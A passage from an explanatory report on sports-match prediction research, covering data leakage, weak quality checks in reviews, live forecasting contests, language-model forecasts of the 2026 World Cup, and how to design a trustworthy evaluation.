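The standard for a "moderate" rating is undemanding. Of the 55 main tasks, 26 reached that rating, but seven of those lacked sufficient validation, 12 had no evidence on calibration or the quality of their probabilities, and two were in both groups. That leaves nine tasks, or 16% of the 55, with a moderate rating and at least some evidence of both kinds.

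### How reliable are the ratings?

The 23 tasks with unavailable inputs can't be used to estimate how common that fault is. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept such studies when they offered a useful contrast with real forecasts, so the true share could be higher or lower than 23 in 87. That decision also affects the other totals. Without those 23 tasks, the share of tasks with a high risk of bias falls from 72% to 64%.

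The researchers also devised the six-part rating scheme themselves. They drew on established guidance, but the overall rating is a judgement rather than a calculated score. They registered their plan in June 2026, after the first round of searches, and updated it in July, after the second round, partly to clarify how they would apply the ratings. They report that the main categories didn't change.

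The two raters, Guan and Jin, agreed surprisingly often. They gave identical ratings to all 87 tasks on five of the six checks, even though choosing between "some concerns" and "high concerns" about leakage takes judgement. They differed on 12 tasks for calibration and on two for the overall rating. By contrast, the title of a 2023 review of prediction studies, which Guan and colleagues cite, reports low agreement between people using PROBAST. Guan and Jin may have been checking judgements already entered in a form, which would make agreement more likely than starting from a blank one. The paper doesn't make clear which they did. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that other teams would need to apply the scheme to show that it gives consistent results.

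Even so, the review identified several of the problems described earlier. Its non-deployable group includes the NBA finals study with 83% accuracy and the model of the 2022 soccer World Cup with 75.42%. It also includes Zhao and colleagues' basketball model, whose 71.54% accuracy seemed too low for a model given the statistics of the game it was predicting. The model could still belong in the group without having those statistics. In some of the group's models, links between data points contained future information. Zhao and colleagues used a network that learns from such links, so later games could have influenced their model even if its other inputs came from earlier ones.

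The review includes no ice hockey studies, so it offers no verdict on the 91.8% result.

### A review that accepted the highest figures

A 2025 review of basketball research by Li and colleagues (not the baseball researchers of that name) reached a much more optimistic conclusion. It covers 34 studies published between 2019 and early 2024. Its abstract highlights three results, 98.90%, 93.81% and 93.3%, as evidence of what artificial intelligence can achieve, but none of them is good evidence of how well it can forecast games.

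The 98.90% comes from the EuroLeague study mentioned earlier, which Guan and colleagues rated non-deployable.

The 93.81% comes from Migliorati (2020), in *Detecting drivers of basketball successful games*, which used the statistics of finished games to find out what helped the Golden State Warriors win. The inputs were the "four factors", a well-known summary of a team's shooting, turnovers, rebounds and free throws. Two of them nearly give the score. The shooting factor counts each three-pointer as one and a half baskets and divides the total by the number of shots, and the free-throw factor divides successful free throws by the number of shots. Therefore

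points per shot = 2 × shooting factor + free-throw factor.

A team with an effective field-goal percentage of 52% and 0.20 made free throws per field-goal attempt scores 1.24 points per attempt, or about 109 points from 88 attempts. Turnovers and rebounds largely determine which team gets more attempts, so a model given all four factors for both teams can usually identify which team won.

In a later doctoral thesis, Migliorati says this work was "not interested in predicting in advance the game winner". The thesis also includes real forecasts, with inputs calculated only from earlier games. The best model with a single type of input reached 67.3% accuracy over 16 NBA seasons and 70.6% on one season. The data and methods differ from those of the Warriors study, so the gap of about 26 points isn't an exact measure of what post-match information added. But the 67.3% is the better measure of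 how well Migliorati could forecast games.

The 93.3% is an R², not an accuracy. The review's own table of results lists an R² of 0.9332 for the study's predictions of the share of games a team wins over a season. R² measures how much of the variation between teams a model accounts for, not how many games it would predict correctly. The inputs included points per game and the gap between a team's efficiency in attack and defence. If those averages came from the same season as the wins, as such a high R² suggests, the model was estimating a team's record from how many points it had scored and conceded.

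### Why the quality check missed this

The basketball reviewers did assess the quality of the studies, and gave them an average of 10 points out of 14. They used a checklist from the *Study Quality Assessment Tools*, which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute developed in 2013 for reviews of medical evidence on subjects such as cholesterol and blood pressure. It is for observational research, including cohort studies, which follow a group of people to see whether those with some exposure, such as a poor diet, are more likely to develop a disease.

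Several of its 14 questions are too easy for a sports study. One is whether at least half of the eligible people took part, and another is whether no more than 20% dropped out. The 34 studies used data on basketball games and had no participants to recruit or keep, so all of them got both points. All 34 also got the same six other points, for example for a clear research question. The total scores ranged only from 9 to 11, which is too narrow to separate good studies from bad ones.

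The checklist has no questions about training and test sets, baselines, or choosing a model by its test score. This is reasonable for its original purpose, since a cohort study usually estimates how strongly an exposure is related to a disease rather than predicting new cases.

The reviewers had to answer whether researchers measured the exposure before the outcome. In a prediction study, the exposures are the inputs and the outcome is the result, so this question could have caught the use of post-match information. The reviewers answered "yes" for all 34 studies, including Migliorati's. But a box score covers the same game as the result, and NHLBI's guidance is to answer "no" when researchers measure both over the same period.

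The guidance also warns that the questions are "not intended to create a list that you simply tally up". One serious flaw can make a result unreliable, however many other points the study earns. A model that uses the final box score would be useless as a forecast even if the study scored 13 out of 14.

The reviewers point out that one EuroLeague model's accuracy fell from 75% in cross-validation to 66.8% on separate games, and they recommend forms of cross-validation that preserve the order of games. But they didn't apply the same caution to the three results in their abstract.

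### How rankings reward flawed tests

Ranking studies by accuracy overrepresents flawed ones at the top. Suppose that 20 of 100 basketball studies use post-match information and half of those score above 80%. Of the other 80 studies, one scores above 80% by luck. Flawed studies then make up ten of the eleven above 80%, or 91%, compared with 20% of all the studies. A reviewer who highlights the three best results will probably pick three flawed ones.

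The ranking then affects conclusions about which algorithms work best. The basketball reviewers conclude that multilayer perceptrons, a standard type of neural network, are among the most effective models, because one of them reached 98.90% accuracy. But logistic regression reached 98.04% in the same study, and in another of the 34 studies, a multilayer perceptron predicted NBA games with 68.85% accuracy. The gap between the two multilayer perceptrons was about 30 points, far larger than the gap between the two algorithms in the first study. The information given to the models and the way researchers tested them are much more likely explanations than the choice of algorithm.

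Inflated results also raise expectations for later work. The reviewers compare their top figures favourably with the 93.20% and 88.26% that an earlier review highlighted. Next to these, a sound forecast with 68% accuracy looks like a failure, and researchers may struggle to publish it. Guan and colleagues also warn that unsuccessful tests may go unpublished, which would make the published evidence look better than the full body of work.

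Like the basketball reviewers, Bunker and Susnjak accepted a suspicious figure, the 91.8% in ice hockey. Rejecting high numbers wouldn't be enough, because a flaw that adds only a few points to accuracy would go unnoticed. Reviewers have to check the inputs and the data split in every study, whatever its accuracy.

### The same faults in other fields

Other fields have these faults too. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. The papers covered 17 fields, including medicine, and identified 294 studies affected by data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound. Papers that document these errors are hard to find because different fields use different names for them, and most reviewers read only the published text, not the code.

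They sort leakage into eight types. The table gives an example of each from sports prediction.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a cricket model on the matches it was trained on |
| Preparing training and test data together | Copying draws before splitting the matches |
| Selecting inputs with the test data | Keeping the statistics most closely related to winning in all matches |
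| Duplicates | Storing a match under both "Man United" and "Manchester United" |
| Illegitimate inputs | Using rebounds from the game being predicted |
| Training on later data | Using spring results to predict autumn matches |
| Related rows in both sets | Splitting the two teams' rows from one match |
| Unrepresentative test set | Leaving out draws |

Not everyone would call the last type leakage, but it inflates scores in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study on diagnosing autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to classify. Leaving draws out of a soccer dataset has much the same effect, because they are also hard to predict.

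The two researchers later extended the list on a Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024, it included 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies. The share of studies affected varies widely, from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. The list has no entry for sport. These shares can't be compared directly with Guan and colleagues' ratings, because each team of reviewers chose its studies and defined errors in its own way.

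### What happened when researchers corrected the errors

To measure how much faults matter, and not just how common they are, Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models were far better than logistic regression. Their search found 124 papers, of which they kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test sets, and shared their complete code and data.

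Four of the 12 papers contained leakage, and only those four claimed an advantage for complex models. All four appeared in leading political science journals. In one, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three papers. In the other, their advantage in AUC, the measure that Roth used, shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

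The leakage had affected the logistic regressions too, but complex models are better at exploiting accidental patterns. A flawed test can therefore exaggerate both a new method's score and its advantage over existing methods. This could easily happen in sport, where the true advantage may be tiny, as it was when Poudel and colleagues compared standard machine-learning methods with Elo ratings in tennis.

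Kapoor and Narayanan also found that nine of the 12 papers gave no confidence intervals or significance tests when comparing models. One test set contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model's reported AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and its lead over simpler models was not statistically significant.

According to the Princeton University website, nobody could have found the leakage in the four papers by reading them. It was found only because the code and data were available. Guan and colleagues worked from published papers, so they could have missed such errors even in tasks they rated highly.

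It is unclear how many sports-prediction papers have been re-run with corrected data. Clegg and Cartlidge re-ran one on women's tennis, but the error they found was in the betting odds, not in how the original researchers had split the matches. Without more re-runs, nobody can say how much of the spread in published accuracy comes from leakage. Among the 49 tasks that raised high concerns about leakage control, some scores could be 20 points too high and others could barely change when corrected.

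## What happens when forecasts are fixed before the matches are played?

In the live tests described here, where every forecaster had to commit before kickoff, the best accuracy was 53.9% for league matches and 66.3% for a World Cup. Bookmakers did about as well. By contrast, some soccer papers report accuracies of 90% or more for predicting wins, draws and losses.

### The 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge

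Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues built the database for the 2017 contest, which they called "a genuine prediction task". Entrants received the date, league, teams and final score of 216,743 past matches, and then had to give probabilities for 206 upcoming ones. The organisers ranked entries by average RPS, where lower is better.

Home teams had won 45.4% of the past matches, away teams 27.5%, and the rest were draws. Someone who gave those three probabilities for every match would average an RPS of about 0.224 if the 206 results followed the same pattern. Useful forecasts had to score below that.

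The leading teams used different methods. Daniel Berrar, Philippe Lopes and Werner Dubitzky, who also helped organise the contest, gave each club four ratings, for attack and defence at home and away. For each new match, their model found the 70 past matches with the most similar ratings and counted the results. If 47 were home wins, 13 draws and 10 away wins, the forecast was 67%, 19% and 14%. Hubáček's team fed pi-ratings into XGBoost. Constantinou's model combined a modified version of pi-ratings with a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, and could forecast a match from past matches that involved neither team.

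Tsokos, Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches*, describe a more traditional statistical approach. One of their methods was the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 2, A has a 60% chance of beating B. The researchers extended the model to allow for draws and let a club's strength depend on inputs such as its points so far that season, its recent results and whether it was newly promoted. They also tried a model that predicts each side's goals, and the two approaches performed about equally well.

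The table combines these entries with the bookmakers' odds and several models that researchers finished after the contest. Most of the figures come from Bunker and colleagues. Multiplying each accuracy by 206 gives the number of correct picks.

| Forecaster | Forecast made before the matches? | Correct picks | Accuracy | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razali's team, CatBoost | No | 115 | 55.8% | 0.1925 |
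| Razali's team, TabNet | No | 115 | 55.8% | 0.1956 |
| Bookmakers' odds | Yes | 107 | 51.9% | 0.2020 |
| Berrar's team, XGBoost | No | – | – | 0.2023 |
| Robberechts and Davis, Elo | No | 106 | 51.5% | 0.2035 |
| Berrar's team, nearest neighbours | Yes | 107 | 51.9% | 0.2054 |
| Hubáček's team | Yes | 108 | 52.4% | 0.2063 |
| Constantinou | Yes | 106 | 51.5% | 0.2083 |
| Tsokos's team | Yes | 111 | 53.9% | 0.2087 |

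Bunker and colleagues give Berrar's contest entry an accuracy of 50.49%, or 104 correct picks, and an RPS of 0.2149. They also call it the best result of the contest, which can't be right with that RPS, because the other three entries all scored better. To win, Berrar's team must have scored below 0.2063. Their later XGBoost model scored 0.2023, which was only a slight improvement on their entry. Bunker and colleagues list 0.2054 and 51.94% for that later model, but these figures fit the contest entry much better. Bunker and Susnjak also list 51.9% for the team, so the entry very probably had 107 correct picks.

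Tsokos's team picked the most winners but had the worst RPS of the four entries. This can happen because nearly identical forecasts can lead to different picks. The bookmakers had a better RPS than every entry, although they got four fewer matches right than Tsokos's team. Luck could easily explain a lead of four. If there had been 21 matches that only one of the two got right, for example, the lead would have needed to be nine to be statistically significant.

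Fixing the forecasts in advance also protected the contest from a mistake in its own data. Tsokos's team found that the database contained the whole 2015–16 Venezuelan season twice and listed 27 matches with wrong dates. A researcher who split the database at random would have tested the model on some matches whose copies were in the training set. Entrants couldn't gain from the duplicates in the contest, because the 206 test matches hadn't been played when the forecasts were fixed.

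### Better scores after the results were known

The top two rows of the table come from Razali's team, who published their results years after the matches. Bunker and colleagues give both accuracies as 0.5582. That is within 0.0001 of the accuracy for 115 correct picks out of 206, so the team very probably used the contest's test matches. The same check can show when a figure comes from other matches. One model in Bunker and colleagues' comparison has an accuracy of 48.88%, which no whole number of correct picks out of 206 can produce. Its developers tested it on seasons from 2000 to 2006.

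An RPS of 0.1925 would be remarkable. The bookmakers improved on the team-blind score of 0.224 by about 0.022, and Razali's CatBoost model improved on it by about 0.031, over 40% more. The model used only past scores, while bookmakers also know about injuries and team news. Its method was also similar to one from the contest, where Hubáček's team had already combined XGBoost, another gradient-boosting program, with pi-ratings and predicted 108 matches correctly.

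Choosing the best of several models could account for part of the gap. Razali's team compared three gradient-boosting programs on more than one kind of rating. If they tried nine equally good combinations, with results as closely related as those of typical soccer models, and picked the one that scored best on the 206 matches, that one would get almost five more matches right than its true accuracy implies. An error in the ratings, such as including the result of the match being predicted, could also have raised the score. That would explain why two very different algorithms, CatBoost and the neural network TabNet, gained so much from the same ratings. But the method may simply be better, or these 206 matches may have suited it.

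The uncertainty matters because Bunker and colleagues conclude, partly from this result, that gradient boosting with pi-ratings is the best available method for datasets that contain only goals. Their comparison collects published figures, so it isn't an independent check. To find out whether the advantage is real, another team would have to run the model with the same settings on matches that Razali's team hadn't seen. Recalculating the ratings from scratch and rerunning the model on these 206 matches could only confirm that the original calculation was right.

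Berrar's later XGBoost result has a milder version of the same problem. The team ran out of time before the deadline and submitted the nearest-neighbour model instead. Afterwards they tested two algorithms with two sets of inputs on the 206 matches, and the RPS ranged from 0.2023 to 0.2164. They had properly chosen each model's settings on past data, but 0.2023 is still the best of four scores, and they calculated it after they knew the match results.

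### The 2023 challenge

The second contest was larger. Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky (2024), in *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models*, report that entrants received data on 302,691 past matches and had to forecast 736 matches scheduled between 14 and 30 April 2023. They could use any public data and had to submit their forecasts by 23:59 on 13 April. Clubs and leagues then rescheduled some fixtures, which left 714 matches for scoring.

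Entrants could predict exact scores, result probabilities or both. The organisers judged exact-score predictions by root mean square error (RMSE), adding the squared errors for home and away goals in each match. If a model predicts 2–1 and the match ends 0–1, the squared error for that match is 4.

The organisers entered their own models unofficially. A nearest-neighbour model that they finished on time had an RMSE of 1.634 and ranked third of 26. The best score, 1.623, came from a version they finished after the deadline because choosing its settings took about two weeks of computing. They chose those settings using only past matches, but only the on-time model's predictions were provably made before the results were known.

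Simple methods did surprisingly well. The organisers included four reference models built from basic statistics, which ranked seventh to tenth with RMSEs between 1.665 and 1.686. Twelve of the 26 ranked models came from other entrants, and nine of those did worse than all four reference models. A paper about any of the nine could have avoided data leakage entirely and still described a model that was less accurate than these simple methods.

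Forecasts based on bookmakers' odds ranked only 14th, with an RMSE of 1.743. This doesn't necessarily mean that bookmakers forecast badly, because the score with the shortest odds is the most likely one but may not have the lowest expected error under RMSE. Suppose a team scores 1.6 goals on average and its goals follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts. One goal is the most likely number, but rounding the average to two gives a smaller expected squared error (1.76 against 1.96).

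The contest also shows how well scores on past matches predict scores on future ones. Berrar and colleagues give both for six of their models, and all six did worse on the future matches. The RPS of the better of two ordinal forests, a kind of random forest for ordered results, rose from 0.2117 on 30,000 randomly chosen past matches to 0.2150 on the 714 future ones. One other model's RPS rose by 0.0143, and the other five rose by 0.0064 or less. All six models faced the same future matches, so some of the rise may be because April 2023 was harder to predict. In 2017, the nearest-neighbour entry scored 0.2105 on past matches and probably did better in the contest, with 0.2054. Tests on past data therefore predicted live performance fairly well when inputs were calculated only from earlier matches, even if researchers chose the test matches at random.

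### Language models at the 2026 World Cup

Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions about a match without a table of inputs. Two groups tested them live on all 104 matches of the 2026 soccer World Cup. Both scored the forecasts against the result after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, so a match that went to extra time counted as a draw.

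*WorldCup Arena* tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Seed 2.0 Pro, all of which could search the web. Before each match, the researchers gave every model the same files on both teams and a bookmaker's handicap, which showed the favourite. They then asked for seven predictions, including the result, the exact score and whether there would be more than 2.5 goals. They updated the files only with finished matches. They sent every request before kickoff because a model might otherwise have looked up the score.

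The models got between 64 and 69 results right, for an average accuracy of 63.9%. Always picking the bookmakers' favourite would have got 67 right, or 64.4%. Only Claude beat this, by two matches. The models picked the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches. They also agreed with one another so often that a majority vote got only 68 right. Each model predicted between 8 and 14 draws, while the researchers counted 27.

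The other group, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, asked for probabilities and supplied only basic details such as the teams, venue and kickoff time. They tested the same versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, along with Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Large. Each model forecast each match at three times: the start of that stage of the tournament, 24 hours before kickoff and two hours before. Each time, it answered two versions of the question, both with and without web search. This produced 12 forecasts per match from each model and 8,736 in total. A program sent the requests and recorded when each one went out.

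The models' average Brier scores 24 hours before kickoff ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, compared with 0.667 for a forecast that gives every outcome an equal chance. None of the 21 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant. Web search made a clearer difference, improving the average from 0.535 to 0.512. Forecasting two hours before kickoff instead of 24 improved the scores with search by only another 0.002.

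Schröder and colleagues also compared the forecasts made with web search two hours before kickoff to the closing odds of 15 to 25 bookmakers per match. Gemini roughly matched the bookmakers, with a Brier score of 0.497 to their 0.498. The other six models scored between 0.500 and 0.529. Gemini's result may partly reflect odds it found online, because the models' explanations mentioned betting markets or odds 60 percentage points more often with web search than without it. A model that repeats the odds it finds will match the bookmakers even if it can't forecast soccer matches itself.

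Three models took part in both tests, so their results can be compared on the same 104 matches.

| Forecaster | Accuracy with team files | Accuracy without team files, 2 hours before | Brier score without team files, 2 hours before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.3% | 61.5% | 0.517 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.5% | 64.4% | 0.500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.497 |
| Bookmakers | 64.4% | 63.5% | 0.498 |

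Claude was the most accurate of the three models in one test, where Gemini came last, and the least accurate in the other, where Gemini came second. The match results were the same in both tests, so the differences must come from the information the models had, the wording of the questions, randomness in the models' answers or how the researchers recorded the scores. A reader who saw only one of the two papers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model forecasts better.

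*WorldCup Arena* tested how stable its own ranking was. It made 10,000 random draws of 104 matches from the tournament, allowing repeats within each draw, and recalculated the points each time. Claude, the winner on points, came first in only 54% of these resampled tournaments. When it added up the same predictions in five ways, three different models finished first.

Distinguishing between forecasters with scores this close would take far more matches. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's advantage over the bookmakers runs from −0.006 to 0.008 on the Brier score. If their true difference were 0.001, a study would need about 10,000 matches, or roughly 100 World Cups, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

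The two studies also seem to report different numbers of draws. Schröder and colleagues report that 27.9% of matches were draws, which is 29 out of 104, not the 27 in the other study. One of the groups may have used the score after extra time for two knockout matches. The difference is small, but Claude's lead over the favourites was also only two matches.

A third live study of the tournament, *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (2026), asked for the three most likely scores of each match and gave partial credit for near misses. Its main measures can't be compared directly with those of the other two.

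### When a language model has already read the result

Live tests are especially valuable for language models because tests on old matches can leak the results, and researchers can't easily prevent this. In an ordinary study, the researcher controls the training set and can remove later matches from it. A language model's developer has already trained it on a huge collection of text that may include reports of the test matches, so the model may have memorized the scores even if the prompt leaves them out.

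*From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to rank likely scores for a soccer season that was already over. The study kept the results out of the inputs and fixed those inputs before scoring the forecasts, but it acknowledges that the model may have memorised the results. The paper calls a future live test "mandatory".

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that it can be misleading to test for memorised answers by comparing a model's forecasts for events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. They tested five leading models on forecasting questions that were all settled after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's training text can legitimately contain more relevant information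 about the period just after the cutoff than about the following year. In soccer, for example, training text that ends in December would cover most of the players in a January match but might miss several players signed the following summer.

Zhang and Stadie suggest two ways to separate memory from legitimate knowledge. One is to check whether error jumps at the cutoff. Useful background knowledge should go out of date gradually, but memorised results stop abruptly, so a jump is evidence of leakage.

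The other method uses a second model that can't have memorised any of the answers. Suppose the first model's average error is 0.05 higher on questions from after its cutoff than on questions from before it, while the second model's error on the same questions rises by 0.03. The extra 0.02 is the estimated benefit of leakage. This works only if the second model's knowledge goes out of date at the same rate as the first's. When the researchers deliberately used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, as the second model, the estimate was too high.

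They also derived a formula for how much a partly remembered result helps. Let b be the squared error of an honest forecast, and let w be how far memory moves the forecast towards the truth, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The error falls by

b × w × (2 − w).

If a model with no knowledge of the result gives the home team a 40% chance and the home team wins, the squared error b is 0.36. If the model vaguely remembers the result and its forecast moves halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Leakage also reduces the error most for surprising results, because forecasts made without it have the largest errors there. A language model tested on past matches could therefore appear good at predicting upsets, which even bookmakers usually miss.

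To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie created leakage on purpose. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the answers from one copy's documents. Training on one document with the answer reduced the average squared error by about 0.01, and training on 64 reduced it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the reduction was 0.128 for the hardest fifth of the questions and only 0.010 for the easiest. Reductions of this size could easily change the ranking of the World Cup models, whose Brier scores 24 hours before kickoff differed by at most 0.040.

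Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage, with its error jumping by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Adjusting the model's score by the full jump could overcorrect for leakage. In the experiment with planted answers, a jump of 0.052 corresponded to an average benefit of only 0.024, partly because the planted documents also made the model worse at later questions. Five other models showed no significant leakage, but the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

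These questions came from prediction markets and forecasting websites, not from soccer research, so the size of the effect in match forecasts is unknown. GPT-5.5's training text ended about six months before the World Cup began, so the model couldn't have memorised any of the scores.

### Faults that a deadline doesn't prevent

When forecasts are due before a match starts, researchers cannot benefit from post-match information, from training on later matches or copies of the test matches, or from choosing a model by its test score, even if they never notice the mistake. Someone can still train a basketball model on final box scores, but the model must then forecast tonight's game without its box score, and its forecasts will be less accurate.

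Even when forecasts are fixed before the matches are played, researchers can make many and publish only the best. Someone who submits 20 sets of predictions under different names, or keeps them in a private file, can later present the luckiest set as a genuine advance forecast. Schröder and colleagues guard against this by publishing all 12 versions of each model's forecasts with their timestamps. In a contest, readers can count the entries, but the winner out of 26 has probably still had some luck.

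Readers also need a reason to believe that the forecasts came before the matches. A contest provides one if entrants send their predictions to someone else before the deadline. Researchers who run their own live test have to publish the forecasts before kickoff or leave a record that outsiders can check.

Missing forecasts are another risk, because they can't be replaced once the matches have been played. Schröder and colleagues also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but they lost access to the model for a time and collected only 580 of the planned 1,248 forecasts. They excluded it from the main comparison. If they had scored it on only the matches it covered, it could have looked better or worse because those matches were easier or harder to predict.

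Finally, forecasts fixed before the matches still need a baseline. The language models' 64% would mean little if nobody had scored the bookmakers' favourites on the same matches.

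## What would a trustworthy evaluation look like?

Researchers who can't wait for new matches can test a model on old ones as if they were still to come. Suppose a researcher has data on all 3,800 Premier League matches from the ten seasons 2016–17 to 2025–26. She wants to know whether a new model forecasts home wins, draws and away wins better than Elo ratings do, and how close it comes to the bookmakers.

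### Preparing the data

The researcher first fixes the decision time by which each forecast must be ready, here 24 hours before kickoff. Guan and colleagues recommend also stating who would use the forecast and for what decision, because this determines which information is fair to use. A bettor who acts a day ahead can't know the official line-ups, so the model shouldn't have them either.

Each input needs a timestamp showing when it became known, so that a program can discard anything later than the decision time. Even match results need one. If a club's September match is postponed to March, the fixture list may still show it under its original round. A program that sorts matches by round would then use the March result to forecast October matches.

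Some inputs, such as expected goals, come from another model trained on past shots. If its developers used all ten seasons, it has learned from matches played after those being predicted. The effect is probably small, but the researcher should check. Davis and colleagues advise evaluating an indicator such as expected goals separately from the model that produces it, since a model can predict shots well and still be a poor measure of how good a team is.

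All rows from one match should share an identifier, and the software should use it to keep those rows on the same side of every split. Splitting by date keeps them together for the final test, but tuning software may still shuffle rows within the training set and put rows from the same match on both sides of a validation split.

The researcher also decides in advance what to do about clubs with no history in the data. Three clubs are promoted to the Premier League each year, and 108 of a season's 380 matches involve at least one of them. Leaving those matches out would change the test considerably, so it is better to give each promoted club a typical starting rating, such as the average for clubs promoted in earlier seasons.

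### Dividing the ten seasons

| Seasons | Matches | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 380 | Letting the ratings settle |
| 2017–18 | 380 | First training set |
| 2018–19 to 2020–21 | 1,140 | Tuning |
| 2021–22 to 2025–26 | 1,900 | Testing |

Every club starts with the same rating, so the first season serves only to let the ratings settle. In the three tuning seasons, the researcher tries different inputs, algorithms and settings. Each version forecasts every round from earlier matches, and the researcher takes the one with the best score to the test seasons. That score will be partly luck, but the luck won't carry over. The 2020–21 season took place mostly without crowds, so a researcher who tuned on it alone might underestimate home advantage.

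Researchers tune the Elo baseline, including its K-factor, in the same way as the new model. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) warns that a new method can look better than it is if researchers tune it carefully but leave the baseline untuned.

Before looking at the test seasons, the researcher writes down the final model, the baselines and one main measure, here log loss. Krishnamachari recommends choosing the main measure in advance because researchers who calculate many can later emphasise whichever looks best.

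The test is a walk-forward evaluation. Before each round, the researcher retrains the model on all earlier matches and saves its forecasts. This takes 190 training runs over five seasons. The ratings update after each match, because matches in one round can fall on different days.

The researcher runs this test once. Anyone who improves the model after seeing the score has used the test seasons for tuning, and needs new matches, such as those from 2026–27, for a fair test. If the researcher later finds a programming error, the honest solution is to correct it and publish both scores.

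This design supports a claim about future Premier League seasons. Davis and colleagues point out that other claims require splitting the data differently. To show that a model works in a new competition, researchers should test it on a competition whose matches were not used in training. A model trained on men's soccer needs a separate test before anyone relies on it for women's soccer.

### What the results table contains

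All the forecasts in the table cover the same 1,900 matches. The figures are invented, but typical of the sport. "Past frequencies" gives every match the same three probabilities, based on earlier seasons, so it always picks the home team. A positive lead means the new model did better.

| Forecast | Accuracy | New model's lead (95% interval) | Log loss | New model's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
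| Past frequencies | 45.0% | 9.0 points (6.6 to 11.4) | 1.062 | 0.087 (0.067 to 0.107) |
| Elo | 53.0% | 1.0 points (−0.4 to 2.4) | 0.985 | 0.010 (0.004 to 0.016) |
| New model | 54.0% | – | 0.975 | – |
| Bookmakers | 55.0% | −1.0 points (−2.4 to 0.4) | 0.960 | −0.015 (−0.022 to −0.008) |

In this example, accuracy can't separate the new model from Elo or the bookmakers, but log loss can, because it uses the probability of each prediction and not just the predicted outcome. The model assigned the actual results about 1% more probability than Elo did, and the bookmakers assigned them about 1.5% more than the model. A researcher could fairly claim that the model improves slightly on Elo, but not that it beats the bookmakers.

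The bookmakers' odds should date from the decision time. If only closing odds are available, the paper should say so, because those odds reflect an extra day of news.

The intervals are for the differences between forecasters' scores on the same matches, not for each score. To allow for links between matches, the researcher can use a block bootstrap, which means drawing 190 rounds at random from the 190 in the test, allowing repeats, recalculating the difference, and doing this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole rounds keeps matches from the same weekend together, but it doesn't allow for a club that the model underrates all season.

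A calibration plot shows whether the forecast probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. The researcher sorts the matches by the forecast probability of a home win, divides them into ten groups of 190, and plots the average forecast in each group against the share of home wins. In a group that size, the share can be off by about seven percentage points by chance, so a small gap between the two is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Draws and away wins need their own plots.

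A second table repeats the scores for each season, which shows whether one unusual year produced the lead. Krishnamachari also advises researchers to show where their method doesn't help, which here might be the opening rounds or matches with promoted clubs.

Finally, the researcher publishes the code and a 1,900-row file giving each match's date, teams, result and forecast probabilities. Anyone can then calculate a different measure or compare a new model on the same matches. Promising to share data on request isn't enough. Kapoor and colleagues cite a survey of 1,792 papers whose authors made this promise, and 93% of those authors didn't provide the data.

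### A real example from esports

Guan and Tung (2026) followed most of these steps in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*. (This is a different Guan from the one who led the review of team-sports papers.) *League of Legends* is a video game with professional leagues in which two teams, blue and red, play a match of one or more games. Guan and Tung collected data on 5,135 games played by 74 teams between 2024 and 2026.

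The main model is a logistic regression with two important inputs: a long-term strength for each team and an average of its past results that gives recent games more weight. The model pulls each team's strength towards the average team's, so that a few early wins don't produce an extreme rating. A more complicated alternative is also trained on margins of victory, such as the difference in gold, the game's currency.

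A game's own statistics nearly reveal its winner. For example, the blue team finished with more gold in 98% of the games it won. But adding nine statistics, all from earlier games, did not improve the forecasts of Guan and Tung's model.

They tested the models in two ways. In the first, they trained on the oldest 80% of games and tested on the newest 20%, or 1,027 games. They removed 115 of these because a team had not yet appeared on the side it was playing, leaving 912. In the second, a walk-forward evaluation, they retrained the models before every scored game, using only games that had already finished. They chose the main model's settings on the first 500 games, kept them fixed, and tested on 4,605 later games.

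The table gives the average squared error, for which always forecasting 50% would score 0.2500 and lower is better.

| Forecast | 80:20 split, 912 games | Walk-forward, 4,605 games |
|---|---|---|
| Recent results only | 0.2382 | 0.2316 |
| Long-term strength only | 0.2286 | – |
| More complicated rival | 0.2274 | 0.2210 |
| Main model | 0.2261 | 0.2208 |

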